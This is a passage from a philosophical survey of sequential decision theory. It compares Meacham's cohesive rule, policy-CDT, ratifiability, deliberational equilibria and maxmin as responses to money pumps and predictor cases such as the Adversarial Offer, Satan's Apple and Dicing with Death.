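As Meacham reads these three approaches, if Eve planned to stop after a million pieces, she must stop there. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that such a plan would still matter to her by then. He considers a trader who offers a customer endless trades, each of which improves on what she holds, though accepting them all would leave her with less than she had at the start. She might plan to stop after a googolplex of trades, but she chose that number arbitrarily, and when she reaches it, she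 would prefer to go on for another googolplex.

She could instead give herself a tiny chance of stopping at each trade. She would then be practically certain to stop eventually, unless she gave in to the temptation to randomize again. This wouldn't be enough for Eve, since refusing one piece doesn't end Satan's offers.

Jaffray also asks why the later selves should cooperate, given that game theory predicts sophisticated choice for selves who don't. He answers that they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. He also considers a minimal bargain, which he calls justifiable choice. Each self promises only that every step it takes will belong to at least one undominated plan, where a plan is dominated if some other plan does better whatever happens.

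This rule would stop the buyer from paying 20 cents on Monday, since refusing both of the seller's offers always leaves him 20 cents better off. It would not stop him from buying a box on Tuesday, because the box might be full. Eve can improve any finite list of pieces by adding another, and any infinite list is worse than taking one piece, so all her plans are dominated and the rule would leave her no permitted step.

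### Meacham's cohesive rule

People who never made a plan get no help from a rule about keeping plans. Meacham's cohesive decision theory applies to them as well. It doesn't require willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment, and it ranks comprehensive strategies by this formula:

Cohesive expected utility of S = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

S is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and each w is a complete way things might turn out. The term ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is her initial utility for w. In the causal version, the supposition is about what following S would bring about. The agent should find a strategy with the highest total and perform the act it assigns to the problem she now faces.

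In the three-day version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's initial credences date from Monday or earlier. A strategy of taking one box on Wednesday is worth $1,000,000, because it leads the predictor to fill the opaque box on Tuesday, while a strategy of taking both boxes is worth $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box on Wednesday, even if it never considered the problem on Monday and nobody offered it a way to bind itself.

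Each of Eve's strategies has the same value as the corresponding list. Again, none is best, so Meacham lets her follow any strategy whose value is within some tiny margin of 1.

If the margin is one millionth, Eve must take each of the first nineteen pieces, because leaving out any one of them would make her worse off by more than that. From the twentieth piece on, some good enough strategies include the piece and others leave it out, so she may take it or refuse it. Meacham points out that his rule therefore permits her to stop but doesn't require it.

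This is an improvement on CDT, which requires her to take every piece. But the rule applies to one act at a time, and for every piece there is some good strategy that includes taking it. Eve could therefore follow the rule at each step, take every piece, and lose the Garden. She could prevent this by picking one strategy and keeping to it, but the rule was supposed to work without that kind of plan.

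Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial credences when she now has better-informed ones. He replies that her present credences still help determine which act the rule prescribes, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. He adds that the objection begs the question if it assumes that a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility relative to her present credences.

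That reply leaves open which credences count as initial. Meacham admits that the ones a person happened to have first seem an arbitrary choice. He prefers the credences she ought to have had with no evidence, and also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion to use those of an ideal subject in her situation. In a second version of the formula, he uses her present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been. But if different people may reasonably start from different credences, two people who now agree about everything relevant could still get different advice.

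Meacham thinks we should accept the rule to the extent that its verdicts seem right, and he acknowledges that some don't. For example, a drinker would enjoy an evening at the bar if she could trust herself not to drink. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule tells her to go, although she believes she will probably start drinking once she is there. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

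### Policy-CDT and the peppermint

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar change to CDT, called policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the agent follows the policy that CDT would have had it commit to on Monday. In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the buyer has four policies. The table gives their values on Monday if he thinks the seller predicted box 1 with probability 0.6, box 2 with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.1.

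| Policy | Causal expected utility | What an observer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the sale | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, then buy box 1 | +$0.20 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse, then buy box 2 | +$1.10 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse, then buy neither | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the boxes contain, paying to cancel leaves the buyer 20 cents worse off than refusing both offers, so policy-CDT never recommends it. The seller can no longer be sure of a profit. But the buyer now refuses on Monday and buys box 2 on Tuesday, and an observer expects him to lose 25 cents. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so a policy he adopts on Monday can't influence her.

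He would avoid both the certain loss and the average loss if he evaluated his policies on Saturday and the seller examined him on Sunday to make her prediction. A policy of buying a box would lead her to leave that box empty three times in four, so its causal value on Saturday is −$0.25. Buying neither box is worth $0, which makes it the best of the four policies.

The result therefore depends on when policy-CDT starts to consider policies. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version that starts at some time before the scenario's first decision, and they test it on a variant of Newcomb's problem. On Thursday, the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, the predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent chooses between one box and two. The prediction uses only Friday's scan.

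The agent makes its first decision on Thursday, when it can still influence the scan, so under policy-CDT it should take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, its first decision is the choice of boxes, and under policy-CDT it should take both. The peppermint has nothing to do with the boxes, and on Thursday the agent may have thought it very unlikely that it would meet the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causal decision theorist may find it unacceptable for such a trivial decision to change how many boxes the agent should take.

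One could avoid this by starting from a fixed point, such as the beginning of the agent's life, as Meacham's rule does if initial credences are the agent's first ones. The peppermint would then make no difference, because the agent would take one box with or without it. But the agent would also take one box in every other Newcomb problem where the prediction came after that point. Taking both boxes is what distinguishes CDT, and many causal decision theorists would not want to give it up in so many cases. An advocate of policy-CDT who wants to keep that verdict in the standard problem has to explain why an earlier decision about something else should change it.

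The version in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision is also difficult for policy-CDT. She and her husband each make only one choice, so neither has a policy that covers both days. She foresees that he would buy a box on Tuesday, so she pays the 20 cents on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear to them how policy-CDT should handle the couple. If the couple still lose the money under policy-CDT, the rule protects one person who makes both choices but not two people who share the same beliefs and bank account.

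Meacham describes an extension of his own theory that would cover cases with several agents. It ranks joint strategies, which assign acts to every possible agent, and requires each agent to do their part in the best one. Husband and wife would then refuse Monday's offer, since a joint strategy that includes paying is worse than one in which they refuse both offers. The extension would help Eve's advisors less. Many joint strategies would be good enough, and for each advisor, some of these include taking his piece, so all the advisors could take their pieces without breaking the rule, just as Eve could.

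### Acting against a present preference

Rules of this kind conflict with a principle that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability. It holds that whether an option is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Policy-CDT violates this principle in the peppermint case, because the agent's choice on Saturday depends on a decision it faced on Thursday. In an online discussion of money pumps, Gustafsson says that giving up separability is a form of resolute choice, which he rejects.

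His criticism is easiest to see with Alex, whose preferences among three computers are cyclic. Alex can escape the money pump by resolving to stop trading once he has A. But he must then refuse when the trader offers him C for a dollar, even though he would rather pay the dollar and have C than keep A.

McClennen could reply that Alex is cooperating with his earlier self, and Meacham could repeat that the criticism assumes the standard rule. Neither reply does much to explain why Alex, who wants C more, should care that he once planned to refuse it.

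The criticism is weaker against the buyer. On Tuesday he wants as much money as possible, just as he did when he made the plan. Following the plan would mean acting against CDT's estimate of what a box is worth, but the two sides disagree about that estimate, and on Monday he expected the purchase to lose him 25 cents. Eve is in a harder position because an extra piece gives her more of what she wants whatever she does about the others, and she has never had a lower estimate of its value.

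Gustafsson also discusses people whose preferences leave some options unranked. They can avoid losing money by adopting a policy, but he argues that this alone is no reason to adopt it, since they could also avoid the loss by ranking all their options. Likewise, policy-CDT saves the buyer from a certain loss, but so does EDT, under which he never buys a box. An advocate of policy-CDT needs a further reason to change CDT in this way instead of abandoning it.

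A plan can also demand more than a person is able to do. In *Binding and small probabilities*, Pruss (2023) says that choosing a strategy and sticking to it seems a good way to handle paradoxes like Satan's Apple, but he describes a case in which it goes badly. In this case, someone ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. He is offered a deal that depends on an event E, with a probability of two in a million, and on a die roll. If E didn't happen, he pays a millionth of a cent. If it did, he must either pay a dollar or gamble on the die. A roll of 1 to 4 wins him a dollar, and a roll of 5 or 6 means a year of torture.

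At the start, the strategy of accepting the deal and gambling looks better to him than rejecting the deal, because he counts its chance of winning the dollar, about 1.33 in a million, and ignores its chance of torture, about 0.67 in a million. But if E happens, he has to accept a one in three chance of a year's torture to avoid paying a dollar. Pruss thinks that he would need to be brainwashed to go through with it.

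This shows the danger of letting an earlier assessment override a later one, since the person then acts on any mistake in the earlier assessment even when he can see exactly what he will lose by it. It is not a direct objection to Meacham's rule or to policy-CDT, because CDT doesn't tell anyone to ignore small probabilities.

Causal decision theorists have another reason to doubt that a plan worth choosing must be worth carrying out. Schwarz argues that controlling two choices together helps an agent make the most of its options, but that when there is a predictor, it can also mean the options are worse. His example is Newcomb Insurance, in which the opaque box may contain $100 and the agent then bets on whether the prediction was right.

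| Plan | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Toss a coin to choose the boxes, bet that it was wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

The second plan is at least as good as the first whatever the box contains. But an infallible predictor would fill the box for someone certain to follow the first plan, and that person would collect $125. If the predictor can't foresee the coin toss and fills the box half the time, the second plan brings in only $75 on average. Schwarz says that when we expect a good plan to be one we can rationally carry out, we aren't imagining cases where people who can choose a plan have worse options than people who can't. His point defends CDT against a general demand that acts match plans. It doesn't explain the buyer's payment on Monday, because the seller had already filled the boxes and the buyer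 faced the same ones whether or not he followed a plan.

### Tuesday's purchase as seen from Monday

The Dutch book against the buyer depends on how he treats his own future purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he treats it as an event like any other, so refusing Monday's offer is worth −$0.25 to him.

He could instead treat the purchase on Monday as he will treat it on Tuesday, as something he brings about whatever the seller predicted. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a causal rule for series of choices that works in this way. They write do(a) for an intervention, which sets the agent's act to a and cuts the act's links to whatever would normally have influenced it. Let h be everything that has happened so far, e the next thing the agent observes, and u(e) its utility. The value of performing a is then:

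V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

The last term is the value of continuing from the next step. The agent calculates it the same way, using the act it will find best at that step. It treats acts it has already performed as evidence about hidden facts, such as the seller's prediction, but doesn't treat its present or later acts as evidence.

With the probabilities used for the four policies, the calculation for the buyer begins on Tuesday. Buying box 2 is then worth $1.10, more than either alternative. His refusal on Monday reveals nothing about the boxes, because the seller didn't try to predict it. The $1.10 therefore carries back to Monday unchanged:

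Value of refusing on Monday = $0 + $1.10 = $1.10

Value of paying to cancel = −$0.20

He refuses to pay, and would refuse whatever he believed about the prediction, since some box always looks worth at least 50 cents more than its price. He needs no resolve to carry out his plan, because on Tuesday CDT also recommends buying box 2.

Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that a causal agent assigns the same probability to its next observation whether it intervenes only on its next act or on all its future acts at once, because an intervention on a later act provides no evidence about the hidden facts. CDT therefore has only one natural extension to series of choices, while EDT has two, depending on whether the agent takes its next act or its whole future policy as evidence.

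On this version of CDT, the buyer no longer faces a certain loss, and his judgments on Monday and Tuesday agree because he uses Tuesday's optimistic estimate on both days. He still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average, which is 5 cents more than the cancellation would have cost. On Monday, he also has to disregard his knowledge that whichever box he buys will probably be empty.

His wife would not have to disregard it, because his purchase isn't one of her acts. She would treat the purchase as an event, value refusal at −$0.25, and pay. The two would then disagree about whether to cancel the sale, even though they have the same information and differ only in which of them was going to buy the box.

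In 2022, Gerard Rothfus proposed a plan-based version of CDT that also removes the mismatch between present and future acts. He was responding to Spencer's Two Rooms, where a follower of CDT takes $35 in Room 1 even though Room 2 contains an envelope with $40. Under Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, she should prefer the room where she can be sure of $40.

Suppose again that she gives a 0.4 chance to box A holding the $100, the same chance to box B, and a 0.2 chance to an even split. If she treats her later choice as an intervention, the plan of entering Room 2 and taking box A is worth:

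0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50

This is more than $35, so she enters Room 2, as the principle requires. But she then takes a box instead of the envelope, and by the earlier calculation she can expect only $26. Rothfus also showed that treating present and future acts alike doesn't always satisfy the principle.

An agent using functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer wherever it was used, including in a predictor's model of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the theory as a generalization of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare such theories by drawing the agent's decision rule as a separate node from its act, with the prediction depending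 on the rule. CDT intervenes on the act, so the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes. An updateless version of CDT intervenes on the rule instead, without first taking into account what the agent has observed. The prediction then changes with the rule, and the agent takes one box without needing an earlier decision about a peppermint. The result about interventions on future acts doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the acts themselves and not a rule that a predictor could have examined. MacDermott and colleagues identify this theory with policy-CDT, and describe functional decision theory as the same approach with logical instead of physical causation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin running the same program, an agent using updateless CDT betrays the twin, since changing one copy's rule has no physical effect on the other's. An agent using functional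 decision theory cooperates, because it treats the twin's rule as a logical consequence of its own. Nobody yet has a formal theory of logical causation, and MacDermott and colleagues say that we can't explain even in principle how an agent would find out what depends logically on its decision rule.

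## Causal theories that change how the choice is evaluated

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays on Monday to escape a purchase he expects to make on Tuesday. Some causal decision theorists think the purchase itself is the mistake, and that a properly stated CDT never approves it. If they are right, he can avoid the purchase without a binding or a plan, as long as he finishes deliberating before he hands over his dollar.

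### Judging an act as one performs it

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the name "orthodox CDT" for the rule that values each box by what the buyer believes before he takes his own choice into account. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, says he doesn't know anyone who has defended such a theory. On his view, an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. By the time the buyer pays for a box, he knows he is buying it and thinks it is probably empty.

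In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow replies that some people, including Brad Armendt, do defend orthodox CDT. But Gallow understands it as the view that an act is permissible at a given time if it has the highest expected utility at that time. Schwarz can accept this, since only the time of choice matters in practice. The remaining dispute is over what the buyer believes about his own choice as he makes it.

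If he is sure by then which act he will choose, that act has to be ratifiable, meaning it must still look best to him. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because someone sure of doing so thinks the opaque box is almost certainly empty and would lose $1,000 by leaving the transparent one behind. Taking only the opaque box is not ratifiable, because someone sure of doing that could still get $1,000 more by taking both.

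In the Adversarial Offer, every option fails. Suppose that if the buyer takes a box and the seller's prediction is wrong, she had expected him to take the other box. If he takes neither and she is wrong, she is equally likely to have expected him to take either box.

| If he is sure he will | Box 1 is worth | Box 2 is worth | Neither is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | $0 |
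| buy box 2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| buy neither | +$1.63 | +$1.63 | $0 |

Whichever option the agent is sure he will choose, another looks better. A theory that permits only ratifiable acts therefore permits neither making the purchase nor declining it.

### Deliberating to a tie

Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation did little to help Eve, but it gives causal theorists a possible response to the buyer's case. Arntzenius (2008) applies it in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* to choices that followers of ordinary CDT regret as soon as they make them. As in Eve's case, the agent gradually shifts his probabilities towards whichever act looks better. In Arntzenius's version, an act gains probability only if it is worth more than the agent's current mixture of inclinations.

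Let a be the buyer's probability that he will buy box 1, and suppose for now that he is sure to buy one of the two. Box 1 contains money if the seller expected him to buy box 2. She did so with probability 0.25 if he is going to buy box 1 and 0.75 if he is going to buy box 2. The causal values of the boxes, after the price, are then:

Value of box 1 = 3 × (0.25a + 0.75(1 − a)) − 1 = 1.25 − 1.5a dollars

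Value of box 2 = 3 × (0.75a + 0.25(1 − a)) − 1 = 1.5a − 0.25 dollars

| Probability of buying box 1 | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −$0.10 | +$1.10 |
| 0.7 | +$0.20 | +$0.80 |
| 0.5 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 0.3 | +$0.80 | +$0.20 |

If he starts 90 per cent confident that he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better by $1.20, so he becomes less confident of buying box 1. If he overshoots and his confidence falls to 30 per cent, box 1 looks better and his confidence rises again. If his adjustments are small enough, he settles at an even split between the boxes, where each looks worth 50 cents more than its price. He can't settle on any positive probability of declining, because at least one box always looks worth at least 50 cents more than its price.

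The two boxes would look equally good even if box 1 always held an extra cent, though the agent would then settle at a probability of about 0.503 for choosing box 1. Arntzenius argues more generally that there is always a resting point if the agent has finitely many acts and revises his probabilities smoothly.

What the buyer should do once he reaches the tie is less clear. Arntzenius tentatively says that the probabilities are themselves the decision. On this view, which he admits is odd, decision theory evaluates how confident the buyer should be of each purchase and doesn't evaluate the purchases. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, describes two other answers. William Harper thought that the agent should let chance decide between the acts, with the probabilities he has reached, and can turn himself into the chance device. James Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*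 (2012), allows him to pick any act that still has some probability, using whatever tie-breaker he likes. (Joyce returned to deliberation in a 2018 chapter that defends CDT against some of Ahmed's criticisms.)

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer will end up torn between the boxes, but can't foresee which he will take. She has to guess, so she leaves the right box empty only half the time. His average gain is:

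1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

She loses the same amount on every sale. Suppose instead that she correctly predicts his choice three times in four. He still thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3, but the one he picks is empty three times in four, so he loses 25 cents on average. Joyce's answer permits him to pick a box in both cases. A buyer who follows it and faces the seller who predicts better expects on Monday to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents to cancel. Deliberation alone therefore doesn't ensure that a theory never approves the bad purchase.

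### Staying undecided

Schwarz treats indecision as a mental state in its own right, which can be better or worse than the acts it leads to. Indecision causes one act or another by a process that looks random to the agent, with chances that match the agent's inclinations. Schwarz objects to Arntzenius's reading because he wants decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, not just with beliefs about behaviour.

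On Schwarz's view, the buyer can't rationally choose box 1, box 2 or neither. He should remain undecided between the boxes, provided the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end. He then makes an average profit of 50 cents. Because he can anticipate this profit on Monday, he refuses to pay 20 cents to avoid it. He does better than a follower of EDT, who buys neither box and gets nothing.

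This is a good answer for that seller, but Oesterheld and Conitzer described a different one. If she couldn't predict what an undecided buyer would choose, the buyer's indecision would act as the kind of unpredictable coin that they rule out. Schwarz therefore has to explain what happens when she can predict the choice.

### A seller who foresees how the tie breaks

In Skyrms's model, the value of indecision is the average value of the options, which is 50 cents here. Schwarz thinks this is wrong when someone can foresee how the indecision will end. If the seller is right about that three times in four, being undecided is worth −$0.25 to the buyer. While the buyer is undecided, he thinks either box would be worth 50 cents if he simply chose it, so he has reason to make up his mind. But once he is sure of choosing one box, the other looks better. He therefore has no ratifiable act and no stable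 state of indecision.

Gallow thinks that indecision shouldn't count as an option, because the theory would contradict itself if it did. He adds it as a third option in Death in Damascus, where a man must choose between two cities and Death can foresee his indecision. Indecision means certain death, so the man ends up giving it no probability and splitting his probability evenly between the cities. But someone evenly split between the cities is undecided, so the theory requires the state it forbids. Schwarz replies that one can't choose indecision, but deliberation may still end in it, and any account that allows this must count the drawbacks of indecision. Once those are counted, the even split is not stable, and the man is left without an answer.

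Schwarz considers several responses to cases where every option fails the usual test. The agent may face a dilemma in which every option is forbidden. Decision theory may offer no guidance, so that no option is either forbidden or permitted. Or there may be a backup rule for choosing among the options.

The case for a backup rule is clearest when Death always foresees how indecision ends but foresees an outright choice only 60 per cent of the time. The man has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if he chooses a city outright and no chance if he stays undecided. He should surely choose a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

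One possible rule ranks each state by how good it is for someone who is in it. For the buyer, declining is worth $0, while buying a box or remaining undecided is worth −$0.25, so he declines and has no reason to pay on Monday. This agrees with Schwarz's intuition that buying neither box is better than buying one. But an act's causal and evidential expected utilities are the same for someone who is sure of performing it, so the rule ranks the three acts as EDT does. A causal theorist can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem by limiting the rule to cases where no option is ratifiable, but he then needs to explain why this measure is suitable only when his usual one fails.

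Schwarz also considers a rule that groups similar options together, and illustrates it with his case Dionysos in Damascus. An agent will visit Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen which, even if the agent ends up there through indecision. If Dionysos foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he will spoil the agent's visit to that city. If he foresaw Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two. Someone else is waiting in Homs to torture the agent.

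| | Foresaw Aleppo | Foresaw Damascus | Foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act, since someone sure of going there thinks the gas is on its way to the other cities. Yet he would probably lose only 1 by going to either of the others. Schwarz can imagine defending Homs as he defends taking both of Newcomb's boxes, but he isn't sure. The alternative is to treat "Aleppo or Damascus" as one option worth the average of the two. Someone sure of taking that option thinks it is much better than Homs, so the pair is ratifiable as a group. If he can't then settle between the two cities, he may go to either.

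This rule gives the wrong result for the two boxes. Someone who is sure he will buy one of them but not which values buying each at 50 cents, so "buy box 1 or box 2" looks better than declining and is ratifiable as a group. If the seller can foresee how he breaks the tie, neither choosing a box nor staying undecided is stable, so the rule permits him to buy whichever he likes. He then loses 25 cents on average, and Schwarz can't see any appeal in the purchase.

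If decision theory makes no recommendation on Tuesday, a buyer who for some reason expects to buy a box should pay the 20 cents on Monday. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be. It would trouble him if CDT licensed choices that together guarantee a loss, but here the theory never licenses the purchase. That answers the charge that CDT gives bad advice, but it leaves the buyer with no advice at the one point where he needs it.

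### Sellers who punish a coin toss

A causal theorist might say that the buyer can always choose by tossing a coin, whose outcome no seller can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise. She needs to predict only his decision to toss the coin, not how it will land, and they see no reason why that decision should be harder to predict than any other.

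If she is right three times in four and he is sure that he will toss the coin, each box has at most a one in four chance of containing money, so he would rather decline. But if he is sure that he will decline, he thinks she has probably filled both boxes, and he wants to buy one. Tossing the coin is therefore no more ratifiable than his other options. The defender could insist that the buyer can also hide whether he will randomise, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think one might then just as well deny that problems like Newcomb's can arise.

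This seller shows that access to a coin doesn't guarantee a stable choice, but she may not make any money. A buyer who thinks she probably expects him to randomise also thinks that both boxes are probably empty, so he declines by ordinary causal reasoning.

The seller does better if she watches the buyer. Suppose she fills the boxes as before, according to which box she expects him to end up with, but removes all the money if she sees him toss a coin to choose one. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so choosing a box that way is worth about −$1. Declining is worth $0, and buying one of the boxes without tossing the coin still looks worth at least 50 cents. A follower of orthodox CDT therefore doesn't toss the coin. He buys the box that looks best and loses 25 cents on average, as he would if he had no coin.

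The seller only has to see the coin to stop the buyer from randomising, which takes no unusual powers of prediction. A buyer who settles ties in his head can still randomise unless she can detect that too, and Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can recognise the brain activity of someone silently reciting "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Indecision is then also worth about −$1. Schwarz's buyer again has no stable choice, and he can no longer say that indecision would have made him a profit.

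### Dicing with Death

Ahmed turned randomisation into an objection to CDT in "Dicing with Death" (2014). The man in Damascus can now pay a small fee, d, to let a coin decide where he goes. Death has foreseen whether he will pay and which city he will choose if he doesn't, but can't foresee how the coin will land.

Suppose that survival is worth 10 and death 0, and let p be the man's probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. The causal values are:

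Ride to Aleppo = 10p

Stay in Damascus = 10 × (1 − p)

Toss the coin = 5 − d

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. That is more than the coin toss is worth, so CDT never recommends the toss. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, because the man is almost certain to die if he chooses a city himself but has an even chance of surviving if he tosses the coin.

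In a post also titled *Dicing with death*, Schwarz answers that the result depends on whether Death can also foresee how the man's indecision ends. The table shows the average value for each theory.

| Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor the end of indecision | 5 | 5 − d |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| only the end of indecision | no stable choice | 5 − d |
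| both | no stable choice; 0 | 0 |

When Death can foresee neither the coin toss nor how indecision will end, a follower of CDT stays undecided and gets the same chance of survival as a follower of EDT, who pays for the coin. Ahmed's objection depends on the case in the third row, where indecision means certain death, so CDT doesn't recommend it. CDT doesn't recommend the coin either, because a man who is sure he will toss it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and could save the fee by riding straight to Aleppo.

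Schwarz finds it awkward that no choice is permitted, but tries to make this verdict more attractive by raising the fee for using the coin to the loss of both arms. If the man is sure that he will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of surviving and let him keep his arms. This makes the toss less obviously right, but it doesn't show that he would survive by going straight to Aleppo, because if he is the sort of person who does that, Death has probably foreseen it. Schwarz allows that tossing the coin comes out best if one ranks the unstable choices.

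Lu's reply, written as an undergraduate dissertation, questions whether Death could have this combination of powers. If Death predicts from the man's past behaviour, he has no record of how the man acts after meeting Death. If he simulates the man's reasoning, he gets only as far as the tie between the cities. The man can't tell how the tie will break, so Lu doubts that even a perfect simulation could.

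The last step goes too far, because a process can look random to the person it takes place in and still be predictable to someone who has a complete copy of it. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of a buyer who is a deterministic computer program, a seller who runs the program also runs its tie-breaker. Their seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, so doubts about an almost infallible Death don't protect the buyer.

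Lu also argues that people favour the coin because they confuse two situations. Penalty kicks can illustrate the difference. A goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of the penalties he faces. The kicker has a gadget that sends the ball left or right at random, but it leaves a small scar on his hand. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements before diving, the kicker should use the gadget as he strikes the ball, because it prevents the goalkeeper from reading him. But if the goalkeeper has already chosen a side and closed his eyes when the kicker steps onto the pitch, Lu thinks the gadget scars the kicker without helping him. Lu thinks Ahmed's coin is like this second situation.

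The comparison correctly separates what the gadget causes from what it is evidence of. But as an argument against using the gadget, it relies on an intuition that may come from disbelief in the example. It is hard to believe that a goalkeeper with his eyes closed would save 99 per cent of penalties, and anyone who doubts this will see no point in the gadget. Lu similarly complains that people who favour the coin haven't fully accepted how Death's prediction works.

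### Judging each box by its worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a change to CDT that doesn't involve deliberation. It may be unrealistic to expect the buyer to have a single probability for each prediction. He could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. Economists call this the maxmin criterion.

Suppose he takes two views seriously. On one, box 1 has a 0.25 chance of containing money and box 2 has a 0.75 chance, and on the other these chances are reversed.

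| | Box 1 probably empty | Box 2 probably empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

He buys neither box, and since he can foresee this on Monday, he doesn't pay to cancel. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes. If his probability that the opaque box is full ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, his lowest expected payoff is $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An act that is better in every state has a higher expected payoff under any probabilities, so its lowest expected payoff is higher too. The buyer therefore avoids both of the seller's traps while keeping the dominance reasoning that led him to CDT.

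The result depends on which probabilities he considers. A box is worth buying if its chance of containing the $3 is above one in three. If his probabilities for each box ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, buying one would have an expected gain of 20 cents in the worst case, so he would buy. He could justify a wider range by including the probabilities he would have after buying either box, but this would reintroduce the evidence from his own act, which CDT excludes.

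The drawback that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss concerns complementary bets, pairs in which one bet wins whenever the other loses. The two boxes are roughly like this, since whenever one is empty, the other is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one bet of such a pair. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities always does, which is how the seller exploits him. The worst-case buyer turns down both boxes, although he knows that at least one contains $3. Seamus Bradley argued in 2012 that an agent with a range of probabilities should reject this requirement, and that doing so lets the agent avoid Dutch books, though Bradley had a very different kind of Dutch book in mind.

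Elga's two bets on a claim H show what this can cost without a predictor. If someone's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A has a worst-case expected value of −$5 and bet B of −$7.50. If she doesn't know that B is coming, she refuses A and then B, and misses the $5 that accepting both would guarantee. If she knows from the start that B is coming, she accepts A because she foresees that she will then accept B and secure the $5.

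Foresight doesn't protect the agent from the $60 swap. In the version with an infallible predictor, suppose he has picked box A and rules out no probability. His worst case is −$100 if he keeps A and −$60 if he swaps it for B, so he swaps and is certain to lose $60. Because the worst-case rule respects dominance, he falls into every trap that works by dominance.

### The swap that survives deliberation

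Requiring ratifiability doesn't rule out the swap either. Swapping is ratifiable, since it looks $40 better to the agent whether he is sure that he will swap or keep A. Deliberation only makes him more confident that he will swap. Schwarz could say of the Adversarial Offer that CDT never permits the bad purchase, but he can't say this about the swap, which he calls more puzzling.

The choice of the original box doesn't explain the loss. The three boxes are equally good, and an agent who knows that he will swap, and thinks the possible predictions equally likely, expects to lose $60 whichever he takes. If he evaluates whole plans in advance, taking a box and keeping it is worth $0 on average, while taking it and swapping is worth −$60. Schwarz's theory then leaves him undecided among the three plans that involve no swap, but once he has taken a box, it requires him to swap.

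Schwarz would be more worried if the agent could foresee that he will want to swap and yet, with the same information, now prefer not to swap later. Schwarz argues that this doesn't happen. Suppose the agent can settle whether he will swap before he picks a box. The predictor has already foreseen which box he will pick and whether he will swap it, and his decision can't change her prediction. Whether or not she foresaw a swap, the next box is worth $100 more than his, so he should already prefer to pay the $60 to swap.

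Schwarz therefore defends the swap, but he admits that it seems odd to pay $60 to exchange whichever box one has chosen.

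## Whether evidential decision theory does better

A follower of EDT would not pay $60 to swap one closed box for the next, because he expects his final box to be worth nothing on average either way. He also buys neither box in the Adversarial Offer, so on Monday he has no reason to pay 20 cents to cancel the sale. In Two Rooms, he passes up the $35 and takes the envelope with $40. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem also advise against buying the seller's boxes, so someone could reject CDT because of these cases without adopting EDT.

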